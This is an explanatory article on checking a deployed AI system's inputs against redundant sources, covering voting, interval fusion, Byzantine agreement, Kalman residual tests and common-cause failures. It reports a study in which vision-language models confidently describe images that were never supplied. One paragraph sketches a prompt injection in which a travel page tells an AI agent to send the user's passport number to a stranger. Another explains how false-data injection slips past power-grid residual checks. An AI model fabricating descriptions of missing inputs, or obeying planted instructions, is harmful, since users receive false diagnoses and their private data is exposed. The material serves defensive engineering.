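# Checking a deployed AI system's inputs against redundant sources

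## What can be wrong with an input, and how it can be checked

A deployed AI model works on whatever data reach it. A hospital's model receives X-rays from an image archive. An AI agent, which is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on what they return, receives the output of those tools. Input validation means testing an input before a model uses it, in order to accept, repair or refuse it. The strongest kind of test is a cross-check, which compares the input with a second source of information about the same fact. Engineers call such a source redundant, whether it is another sensor, a document or a separate calculation. Two sources can also be wrong together, so most of the difficulty lies in deciding when a second source is independent enough for its agreement to be evidence that the input is correct.

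The metadata that describe an input, such as an X-ray's body part, side and patient, can be wrong. For example, a hospital might use a model to look for lung disease on chest X-rays. If a patient has a hand and chest X-rayed on the same visit and someone mixes up the labels, the hand image is archived with the tag "chest". Software that routes images by tag then sends the hand image to the chest model. An audit cited in *Practical applications of deep learning* found that the body-part tag was wrong in 15.3% of cases.

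In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) gave CheXnet, a widely used design for chest X-ray classifiers, 3,860 images from each of three collections of non-chest X-rays, one of them of children's hands. The model classified every image as showing lung disease.

Wollek and colleagues had trained the model on 78,468 chest X-rays, with one output for each of 14 diseases and one for "no finding". A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns each raw score x into a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. No output stands for "this is not a chest", and the training images included no hands, so the model was never trained to give a hand low scores. The number estimates the chance of disease on the assumption that the picture shows a chest.

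The scores do run lower for an image of a hand, but not by enough for a low score to serve as a warning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the model's highest raw score separated chests from other images at only 0.73. Wollek and colleagues added about 3,000 non-chest images to the training set, half of them ordinary photographs, and trained the model to output zero for every class on these images. Separation rose to 0.999, with no clear harm to the diagnosis of real chests.

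### Five faults

A hand in place of a chest is only one way an input can be wrong. Most faults fall into five overlapping categories.

An input is missing when the model should have received something and did not. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without providing the images. The models described the missing images in confident detail more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly add, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, its most common answers included melanoma and heart attack. A model can therefore diagnose cancer from a photograph of a mole that failed to upload.

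An input is corrupted when a fault alters it between the thing being measured and the model. The FDA notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* describes skin-worn sensors that reported glucose levels lower than the true ones. A patient who trusts such a reading may skip insulin or eat too much sugar. By 7 January 2026 the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. This kind of fault is silent, meaning that the wrong input arrives in the expected format with no error message. Silent faults also affect AI agents when their tools return well-formed but wrong answers.

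An implausible input is one that is impossible or very unlikely given general knowledge, such as a sea water temperature of 60 °C. Implausible inputs are sometimes correct, so the term does not mean that an input is wrong.

An out-of-date input was once correct. A screenshot of a booking page taken an hour ago may show a seat as available when someone has since bought it.

Finally, an accurate input can be attached to the wrong person or thing. The hand X-ray tagged "chest" is a mild case because the mistake is visible in the image. A chest X-ray filed under another patient's name is harder to catch, because it is a good image of the right body part and nothing about it looks odd.

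### Checks, from weakest to strongest

There are six kinds of check for these faults, ordered roughly from least to most resources required. Each uses more outside information than the one before.

| Check | Missing | Corrupted | Implausible | Out of date | Wrong person or thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Yes, unless a blank stands in for it | Only if the damage breaks the format | No | Yes, if the time stamp is honest | No |
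| Permitted range | Only if the filler value is out of range | Gross errors only | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Consistency within one record | Often | If another field contradicts it | Yes, if fields conflict | If the dates conflict | If the record contradicts itself |
| Comparison with past data | Yes, as a gap in the series | Jumps and frozen values, but not slow drift | Yes | If old values repeat | If the person's history is distinctive |
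| Comparison with a prediction | The prediction can stand in | If the error exceeds the prediction's own | Yes | If the situation has moved on | If the prediction is specific enough |
| Comparison with an independent source | Yes, and it can fill the gap | Yes, unless one cause spoiled both | Yes, and it can confirm a true oddity | Yes, if the second source is fresh | Yes, unless both use the same wrong identity |

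Oceanographers use a version of this sequence. U.S. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of In-situ Temperature and Salinity Data* (2016), written for the American network of ocean sensors, lists 13 tests in order of use. The format tests check whether a message arrived within its time window and has the right number of characters. The range test then rejects values the sensor could not physically report and flags values outside narrower limits that the operator picks (one example in the manual is −2.5 to 40 °C for sea water).

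Checking a record for internal consistency requires two facts that should agree. If temperature jumps while salinity does not change, U.S. IOOS suggests marking the temperature as suspect. For X-rays, the two facts can be the tag and the image. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* presents a model that sorts X-rays into seven body regions from the image alone and scores above 0.99 on the scale used earlier. A hospital that ran it first would have a good chance of catching the hand X-ray before it reached the chest model.

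Checking that an image is of the right kind would not stop a chest X-ray from the wrong patient. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder this fault is to catch. They trained models that answer questions about images to decline when the image was black, a wrong image of a different kind, or a wrong image of the same kind. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the rate at which the model answered as though it had the right image fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images of a different kind. On wrong images of the same kind, it fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. This training teaches a model to detect images that do not fit the question, so it helps less with another patient's chest X-ray, which does fit.

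A reading can also be checked against others from the same sensor over time. The ocean manual's flat-line test marks a reading as suspect when three in a row are equal and as failed when five are, which catches a sensor stuck at a plausible value. Its spike test compares each reading with the average of its two neighbours; in the manual's example, a difference of more than 3 °C is suspect and one of more than 8 °C is a failure. Slow drift passes these tests because each reading is close to the last and the past data drift along with the sensor. U.S. IOOS acknowledges that automated real-time checks will most likely miss it.

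A prediction can catch drift if it draws on something other than the drifting sensor. The check uses the residual, which is the difference between a reading and the value predicted for it from other information. A glucose reading far below what a patient's meals and insulin would predict leaves a large residual, even if the reading is within range and close to the previous one. The check can't detect a sensor error smaller than the prediction's own normal error.

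The FDA advises users of the glucose sensors to check a second source, a blood glucose meter, when readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. Patients therefore use a check that takes little effort to decide when to make one that takes more. The meter is useful because it takes its own measurement from a drop of blood and does not depend on the faulty sensor. However, a patient who notices nothing odd will not use the meter.

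U.S. IOOS describes the ideal neighbour for an ocean sensor as one in the same place that uses different technology and is serviced at a different time. A design defect is less likely to affect two technologies, and instruments serviced at different times will not carry the same growth of barnacles and algae. This reduces the risk of what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several sources wrong at the same time. A clerical error can also be a common cause. If a clerk enters the wrong patient number, and the software uses that number to fetch a blood test for comparison with an X-ray, the two will agree about the wrong patient.

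The source also has to be close enough to measure the same thing. In the sea, readings can differ considerably between points a few hundred metres apart horizontally or less than ten metres apart in depth. Good neighbouring sensors also cost money. The manual requires the format, location, range and seasonal tests, but comparison with a neighbouring sensor is only "suggested", although U.S. IOOS regards it as potentially the most useful test of all.

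### When a check fails

A check is of little use unless it leads to a response. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor compares its measurements with an acceptable range and returns a verdict that triggers a fallback or an alert. The paper also recommends that developers test the monitors on artificial bad inputs before relying on them, and keep logs afterwards so that missed faults can be found.

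The system can refuse the input and either give no answer or use a fallback, such as another sensor or a simpler rule that does not need the missing value. Recital 75 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page, mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt operation when certain anomalies appear. Interruption is more suitable for a queue of X-rays than for an aircraft in flight. The system can also repair the input, for example by correcting the tag from "chest" to "hand" or by filling an empty field with an estimate. A repair that leaves no trace hides the fault from anyone who uses the data later, so U.S. IOOS wants the original flags left unchanged and any later verdict recorded as a separate set. Finally, the system can ask a person, or carry on with a warning attached. The ocean manual's middle flag is such a warning, and is called "suspect or of high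 interest" because an extreme reading may be the first sign of a real event.

The right choice depends on what fraction of alarms are real, which is usually lower than people expect. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is corrupt, and a check flags 99% of corrupt inputs and 1% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are corrupt, and the check flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound inputs. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1 in 11.

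If the flagged inputs then go to a second check with the same error rates, how much it helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If they are, it flags about 98 of the 99 corrupt inputs and about 10 of the 999 sound ones, so roughly 10 in 11 of the remaining alarms are real. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it flags all 1,098 inputs again and adds no information.

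A simple rule says when to refuse. Let p be the chance that a flagged input is wrong, H the harm of acting on it if it is wrong, and R the cost of refusing it, including delay, staff time and whatever risk the fallback carries. Refusing beats using the input when

p × H > R.

If p is 1 in 11, refusing is better when acting on a bad input would do more than 11 times the damage of refusing. The hand X-ray easily meets this condition. A radiographer needs a few seconds to see that it is a hand, whereas a false report of lung disease could move the image up the queue, ahead of a patient with a collapsed lung.

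The rule is harder to justify when the check is crude. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, training the model to decline bad images also raised its refusal rate on good ones, from 2.6% to 14.8% on average across the four runs. At the higher rate, if 1 image in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 1 in 100 refusals would be correct, even if the model caught every bad image. Refusing would then be worthwhile only if using a bad image did more than 100 times as much harm as a refusal.

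### The law, and hostile text

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", so redundancy is optional. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the start of the requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission may limit the requirement for products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

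Article 15 sensibly deals with deliberate attacks in a separate paragraph. False data are wrong statements about the world, such as a page showing a fare of 300 euros when the fare is 400. Hostile instructions are text written to take control of the model. A travel page might show the correct fare but also contain a sentence telling any AI agent that reads it to send the user's passport number to a stranger. Comparing the fare with the airline's own site would confirm the fare but would not stop the attack, because the danger comes from the agent treating something it read as an order. The defences against this are keeping instructions apart from data and limiting what an agent may do without permission. An attacker can also plant false data, in which case a cross-check can help only if the attacker cannot tamper with the second source as well.

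## Theory: what voting among several sources can guarantee

Suppose a patient wears two glucose sensors, and one reads 3 mmol/L while the other reads 6. At least one is wrong, but the two numbers alone do not show which. If a third sensor reads 6.1, either the 3 is wrong or the other two sensors are wrong in nearly the same way. When sensors fail rarely and for separate reasons, a double failure is much less likely than a single one, so the system can discard the 3 and continue operating.

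We can calculate exactly how far a system can rely on such a vote, given assumptions about how the sources fail. The most important assumption is usually that they fail independently.

### Two out of three

Take three sources that each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open. Each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least two sources are wrong. A given pair is wrong while the third source is right with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three are wrong with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

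3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about 1 failure in 3,400 votes, compared with 1 in 100 for a single source. Yes-or-no questions are the worst case, because two wrong sources must give the same wrong answer. If there are many possible answers, two wrong sources will often disagree, and the system will at least detect that there is no majority.

John von Neumann (1952) derived the formula in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. His scheme feeds the same data to three identical machines and takes the majority result. This corrects errors made by the machines but not errors in the data. For example, if a chest X-ray model mistakenly finds lung disease in an X-ray of a hand, three copies of the model would all make the same mistake. To catch a bad input, a system needs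 several sources for the input itself.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, applied the formula to computers for space and military use. They pointed out that voting doesn't help if each copy is wrong more than half the time, and helps most when the copies are already reliable. At p = 0.01 the vote cuts the error rate by a factor of 34, but at p = 0.3 it only cuts it from 30% to about 22%.

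Voting can also increase errors when the sources differ in quality. Suppose one source is wrong 1% of the time and the other two are wrong 20% of the time. Von Neumann's formula for unequal sources gives the vote a failure rate of 4.3%, compared with 1% for the good source alone, because the two poor sources sometimes outvote the good one.

A third source does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong answers a system accepts. With two independent sources at p = 0.01, a system that refuses whenever they disagree accepts a wrong answer only when both are wrong. This happens 1 time in 10,000, about one-third the error rate of the three-way vote. However, the system refuses about 1 input in 50, whereas the vote always gives an answer. Two sources may therefore be enough where refusing does little harm, while a third is more useful where the system has to act.

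### Readings that never match exactly

Two good thermometers in the same room might read 20.1 °C and 20.4 °C, so a vote that requires identical answers would produce no majority. One solution is to take the median, the middle reading when all the readings are sorted.

Suppose there are 2f + 1 readings and at most f of them are faulty. The median has f readings on each side. If it were higher than every correct reading, then the median and the f readings above it would all be faulty, which is one more than the assumed maximum. The same argument rules out a median lower than every correct reading, so the median lies within the range of the correct ones. If a third thermometer in the room reads 35 °C, the median is 20.4 °C, while the average is about 25.2 °C, well above both good readings.

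The median ignores how accurate each sensor is. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) instead treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. A thermometer that reads 10.5 °C and is accurate to within 1.5 °C gives the interval [9, 12].

Suppose four sensors give [9, 12], [10, 13], [11, 14] and [20, 22], and at most one is faulty. At least three sensors are working, so the true value must lie in at least three of the intervals.

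| Range of values | Number of intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 1 |
| 10 to 11 | 2 |
| 11 to 12 | 3 |
| 12 to 13 | 2 |
| 13 to 14 | 1 |
| 20 to 22 | 1 |

Only the values from 11 to 12 lie in three intervals, so the answer is [11, 12], which is narrower than any of the four readings. The sensor that gave [20, 22] must be faulty, because its interval does not overlap the answer. In general, if at most f of n sensors are faulty, the method returns the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f intervals. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to verify that this range always contains the true value.

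A small change in one sensor's interval can make the method's output jump, which matters when that output controls a machine. Suppose the fourth sensor's interval drifts down from [20, 22] to [13, 15]. When its lower end is at 13.01, the answer is still [11, 12]. When it reaches 13, the value 13 lies in three intervals and the answer jumps to [11, 13]. Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through to the equipment as a "thump". It is also no longer clear which sensor is faulty. The intervals [9, 12] and [13, 15] do not overlap, so one of them must be wrong, but it could be either.

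Rushby prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, which avoids the jump. With at most one fault, its interval runs from the second-highest lower limit to the second-lowest upper limit. For the original four readings this is [11, 13], and it doesn't change when the fourth interval drifts down to [13, 15]. The interval is wider than Marzullo's at first, but small changes in the readings change it only slightly.

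A faulty sensor can also give an interval that is much too wide. Suppose two working sensors give [9, 12] and [11, 14], and a faulty one gives [0, 100]. Every value from 9 to 14 lies in at least two of the intervals, so the answer is [9, 14], which is wider than either good reading. If a third working sensor gives [10, 13], the answer narrows to [10, 13]. Marzullo proved that when fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the answer is no wider than at least one working sensor's interval, so this guarantee requires at least four sensors to tolerate one fault.

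### The Byzantine generals

In the examples so far, one computer collects all the readings and does the voting. The problem is harder when several computers vote separately and must act together, because a faulty source may send them different values. This can happen by accident, such as when a weak electrical signal on a shared wire registers as 0 in one computer and 1 in another.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the problem using generals besieging a city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

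If one of three generals is a traitor, they cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that his own order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 received an order to retreat, he has to retreat whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

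A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each then follows the majority of the three orders he has seen. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones each still have two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they all see the same three orders and make the same decision.

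Coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If some method worked for 3f generals, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would still work. This contradicts the result that three generals cannot cope with one traitor.

This stronger condition does not apply when there is only one receiver. If a hospital server collects three readings and passes one value to one model, a faulty sensor cannot send different values to different receivers, so 2f + 1 readings are enough for the median. Marzullo's method also assumes that a single program reads the sensors. He notes that copies of the program would need an agreement procedure to share the sensors' values.

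The condition also disappears if every message carries a signature that nobody can forge. A lieutenant can then no longer misreport the commander's order, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing what they received. However, a signature proves only who sent a message, so a signed sensor reading can still be wrong.

Agreement among the receivers is also not evidence that the value is correct. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method ensures only that all working computers use the same input, and that this input may be meaningless if the device supplying it is faulty. For important inputs, they recommend using several devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system.

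### Failures with a shared cause

The two-out-of-three formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the sources fail independently. Von Neumann also gave a limit that doesn't require independence. With a perfect voter, the chance of a wrong result is at most the sum of the three sources' error rates, or 0.03 when p is 0.01.

The true worst case for a vote on one fact is half of that, which is still worse than using a single source. It occurs when errors always affect exactly two sources at a time. An average of 0.03 sources are wrong per vote, so the probability that two are wrong together and the vote fails is 0.03 / 2 = 0.015, compared with 0.01 for a single source.

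Real sources usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Ice can block several of an aircraft's sensors at once, and separately written programs or separately trained AI models can make the same mistake. Engineers can estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, described in a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. In this model, a fraction β of a component's failures have a common cause that makes every copy fail together, and the remaining 1 − β are independent.

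Let p be 0.01 and, for illustration, let β be a tenth. Each source then fails on its own with probability 0.009, and all three fail together with probability 0.001. The vote fails if the shared failure occurs or, when it does not, if at least two sources fail on their own:

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124.

This is about four times the 0.000298 expected if the sources failed independently, and most of it comes from shared failures, which adding more sources cannot reduce.

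| Number of sources | Chance that the majority is wrong, if independent | Chance that the majority is wrong, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.000298 | 0.00124 |
| 5 | 0.00000985 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 0.00000034 | 0.00100 |

If the sources fail independently, going from three to seven makes the vote almost 900 times less likely to fail. If they share a tenth of their failures, the same change reduces the risk by only a fifth, and adding more such sources can't bring it below 0.001. Making the sources more different works better. If three sources share a twentieth of their failures instead of a tenth, the vote fails with probability 0.00077, which is lower than for seven sources that share a tenth.

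Independent failures make the vote wrong with probability of roughly 3p², and shared failures do so with probability βp, so shared failures matter more once the shared fraction β exceeds about 3p. That threshold is 3% for sources that are wrong 1% of the time, and only 0.3% for sources that are wrong 0.1% of the time. The more reliable the individual sources are, the more independent they have to be for 3p² to remain a good estimate of how often the vote is wrong.

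The shared fraction varies with the equipment and the cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated it from US nuclear plant data for 2006 to 2020 in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. When a motor-driven pump failed to start, the estimated chance that the same cause had also disabled its partner was about 1.1%. For failures with environmental causes, such as heat or vibration, it was about 3.5%.

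These fractions are hard to measure because shared failures are rare. The nuclear records contain about 33 a year for 1997 to 2001 but only about 3 a year for 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that this decline will make estimates more difficult. A hospital with three data feeds and a few years of logs would have much less evidence, so it would probably have to look for shared causes by tracing where each feed gets its data.

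The beta-factor model also leaves out causes that affect only some copies. A two-out-of-three vote fails if such a cause spoils just two sources. Nuclear engineers now mostly use models that count failures of two, three or more components separately, but the NRC still considers the simpler model useful when data are scarce.

### Choosing the limit, matching the readings and building the voter

The guarantees for medians, intervals and generals all require a limit, f, on the number of faults. The designer has to choose f and cannot confirm it from the readings. Suppose the true value in the four-sensor example is 21, and the three sensors that agree are wrong because a technician calibrated them against the same bad reference. With f set to 1, Marzullo's method still returns [11, 12] and identifies the only working sensor as faulty.

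A higher limit is safer but gives a wider interval. With f = 2 the method returns [10, 13], which still misses the true value. With f = 3 it returns [9, 22], which contains the true value but is too wide to be very useful. If faults come and go, the limit must also cover every sensor that fails at any point while the system collects the readings, even if no two fail at the same moment.

The sources' readings must also be comparable as measurements of the same quantity at the same time. Marzullo handles old readings by widening their intervals. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C and the temperature can change by at most 0.1 °C a minute, a reading taken 20 minutes ago gives the current temperature to within 2.5 °C. A source can measure a different quantity if a known law relates it to the one being checked. For example, a pressure gauge can replace a thermometer in a sealed tank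 of gas, although any error in the assumed amount of gas causes an error in the calculated temperature.

Finally, the voter itself has to work. If it gives the opposite of the correct majority with probability ε, von Neumann's formula for the total chance of error becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the result is 0.0013, most of which comes from the voter. If the voter is as unreliable as the sources, with ε = 0.01, the result is 0.0103, which is worse than using one source with no vote. In an AI system, the voter may have to decide which records belong to the same patient, or whether two differently worded documents agree. These decisions can go wrong much more often than a simple count.

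Lyons and Vanderkulk showed that engineers can triplicate the voters too. They considered a computer with only a 37% chance of completing its task without a failure. Dividing it into 67 modules, with three copies of each module and its voter, raised the chance to 95% and took about 3.2 times as much equipment. The best design reached 98.8% with 1,000 modules and about six times the equipment. Dividing the computer further made it less reliable, because each extra module needed voters that could also fail.

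## Theory: comparing a reading with a prediction

Voting needs at least three sources, but many systems have only one sensor for a given quantity. A car may have a single accelerometer, but its computer can still check the readings because physical laws connect acceleration, speed and position. Suppose the wheel sensors show 20 metres per second, and the accelerometer then shows 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The wheel sensors should then show 21 metres per second. If they show 25, the residual is 4 metres per second, and either the wheels are spinning on ice or the accelerometer is reading too low.

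If the car holds its speed for the next five seconds and satellite positions show that it covered about 105 metres, it was travelling at about 21 metres per second and the wheel reading was wrong.

Engineers call this analytical redundancy. Chow (1980), in *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, separates direct redundancy, where readings must agree at the same instant, from temporal redundancy, which connects readings taken at different times. The car's rule is temporal:

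v(k + 1) = v(k) + T × a(k),

where v(k) and a(k) are the speed and acceleration at step k, and T is the time between steps. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divide the task into calculating residuals and deciding whether they indicate a fault. The calculated speed acts as a substitute for a second speed sensor, or a "synthetic measurement", as Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984) call it in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*.

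With enough such rules, a system can also work out which sensor is faulty. A fault breaks the rules that involve the faulty sensor and leaves the others intact. If only one of the car's three sources is wrong, the pattern identifies it:

| Comparison | Wheel speed wrong | Acceleration wrong | Satellite position wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed and acceleration | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Wheel speed and satellite position | Fails | Holds | Fails |
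| Acceleration and satellite position | Holds | Fails | Fails |

In *Development of a Central Sensor Plausibility Check for the Vehicle Movement*, Rehm and Hofmann (2004) proposed a shared check of this kind at the car-parts maker Bosch. It would pool the sensors cars already carry for navigation, anti-lock brakes and stability control.

Ice can make all four wheels slip together, but it does not affect an accelerometer. However, different kinds of sensor are not always independent. Some navigation units estimate position from wheel speed when the car is in a tunnel, so their estimate will agree with the wheel sensors even when those sensors are wrong.

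The rule used to make the prediction can also be wrong. On a 5% slope, gravity changes a simple accelerometer's reading by about 0.5 metres per second squared. A computer that ignored the slope would mispredict the speed by about 5 metres per second after ten seconds, even if every sensor worked. Chow therefore recommends relying on the relations that are known most accurately. In an aircraft, acceleration is the rate of change of velocity by definition, whereas the formulas for aerodynamic forces come from experiments and can be rather inaccurate.

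NASA tested the approach in flight on an F-8, a jet with computerised controls and two of each sensor under test. Deckert (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*, describes how the software compared each pair to detect a fault, then used predictions from other sensors to decide which of the two had failed. In the last three flights it did this very well on simulated faults, except that it struggled to identify a faulty accelerometer during hard turns. Deckert traced the problem to the two Mach meters, which measure speed relative to the speed of sound. Both appeared to have the same error of −0.05, and both took their air pressure from the same openings. When he removed that error from the recorded data, the software identified the faulty accelerometer without difficulty.

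### The Kalman filter and the residual test

No prediction is exact, so a system has to decide how large a residual is too large. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of a quantity and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. At each step it predicts the next value, compares the prediction with the new reading, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction it moves is called the gain, which is larger when the prediction is uncertain and smaller when the sensor is noisy.

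Suppose the filter predicts a speed of 100 km/h with a variance of 1, and the wheel sensor has a variance of 3. If their errors are independent, the residual has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2. The gain is 1/4, so if the sensor reads 106, the filter would normally move its estimate to 101.5.

Before doing so, it can test the reading by squaring the residual and dividing by its variance:

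(106 − 100)² / 4 = 9.

If the model is right and the errors follow a bell curve, this number has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. The system therefore flags a reading when the number is above 6.63. It can discard the reading and carry on with the prediction, although the estimate becomes less certain with every reading it discards.

A reading of 103 gives 9 / 4 = 2.25 and passes. In this example, the test flags only residuals larger than about 5.15 km/h. With a constant sensor error of 3 km/h, any one reading would have about an 86% chance of passing.

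Lowering the threshold would catch more of these errors but raise more false alarms. Even the 1% threshold produces a false alarm every ten seconds on average if the sensor reports ten times a second. Averaging works better. The mean of 16 independent residuals has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, so a constant error of 3 now scores 36 and is easy to detect. However, averaging delays detection by 16 readings, and it works only if the predictions do not shift toward the faulty readings in the meantime.

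### Finding a faulty satellite

Satellite navigation uses the same idea with several measurements at once. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's travel time. It has four unknowns, its three position coordinates and the error in its clock, so it needs four satellites. With exactly four, some position and clock error will normally fit the measurements perfectly even if one measurement is badly wrong, so there is no residual to test.

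The receiver can use its measurements from four satellites to predict its distance to a fifth, which provides a check. If the measured distance does not match the prediction, at least one of the five measurements is wrong. The receiver cannot tell which, because whichever one it leaves out, the remaining four will be consistent with each other.

With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and test the remaining five. If only one is faulty, the five good ones agree when it is left out, while every other group of five still includes the bad measurement. The receiver can then exclude the faulty satellite and keep navigating.

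In aviation, this method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, which covers an advanced version, dates it to the late 1980s. The counts of five and six are minimums, because the test also depends on where the satellites are in the sky. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) includes calculations for an aircraft approaching an airport when 21 satellites were working and the US military was deliberately degrading the civilian signal. The requirements were at least a 99.9% chance of detecting a fault that pushed the position error over 0.3 nautical miles, and no more than one alarm per 500 hours. Receivers could meet the requirements for detecting a fault 71% of the time and for identifying the faulty satellite 38% of the time. Adding a barometric altimeter, which uses air pressure instead of satellites, raised these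 figures to 91% and 81%.

Modern receivers can combine several countries' satellite systems. According to *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM*, this gives them 25 to 35 satellites instead of about five to ten. However, using more satellites makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

### Errors that leave little or no residual

A Kalman filter's estimate can drift towards a faulty sensor's readings. Suppose the wheel sensor suddenly starts reading 6 km/h too high, the gain stays at 1/4, and the system flags bad readings but still uses them. Ignoring noise, the first residual is 6, which scores 9 and raises an alarm. The filter then moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards the wrong reading, so the next residual is 4.5, which scores 5.06 and passes. The residuals keep shrinking as the estimate settles on the wrong speed, so there are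 no more alarms.

A slow drift may never raise an alarm. If the sensor's error grows by 0.1 km/h with each reading, the residual levels off at 0.1 / (1/4) = 0.4 km/h, where the filter's correction equals the growth in the error. The score is then only 0.04. After 100 readings, the sensor is wrong by 10 km/h and the prediction by 9.6.

Chow compares three ways of predicting the speed, each with a different weakness:

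| Basis of the prediction | Constant error in the speed sensor | Constant error in the accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| The previous speed reading plus acceleration | Visible for one step | Constant residual |
| A starting speed plus all later acceleration | Stays visible | Growing residual |
| A filter that keeps correcting towards the speed readings | Fades | Residual levels off |

The middle method is the best at revealing a faulty speed sensor, because it stops using that sensor after the start. But it accumulates the accelerometer's errors. An acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared becomes a speed error of 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h, within a minute. The system therefore has to restart the prediction regularly from a trusted speed.

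Some false data leave no trace at all, however sensitive the test. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for the method that control centres use to estimate the state of a power grid. Let z be the list of m meter readings, x the n unknown quantities that describe the grid, and e the meter errors. In the simplified linear model they studied,

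z = Hx + e,

where H is a table of numbers that follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large.

An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds a = Hc to the readings. The best-fit estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

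This is exactly the old residual, so the false readings pass whenever the original ones did.

In a simple case, two power lines carry 10 and 4 megawatts into a third, which carries 14. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 15, the flows no longer add up. If the attacker also changes the third to 19, they add up again, and the control centre accepts two readings that are each 5 megawatts too high.

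Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can carry out some undetectable attack. In the three-line example, that is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 meters. A well-chosen set can be much smaller. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed only 10 to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. The attacker must know H and be able to alter the readings, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

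Accidents can have the same effect. If a software error multiplies every reading by 1.1, the three flows become 11, 4.4 and 15.4 megawatts, which still add up. One meter that reports by a separate route would expose the error, because its reading would not fit the others.

### When the predictor is a learned model

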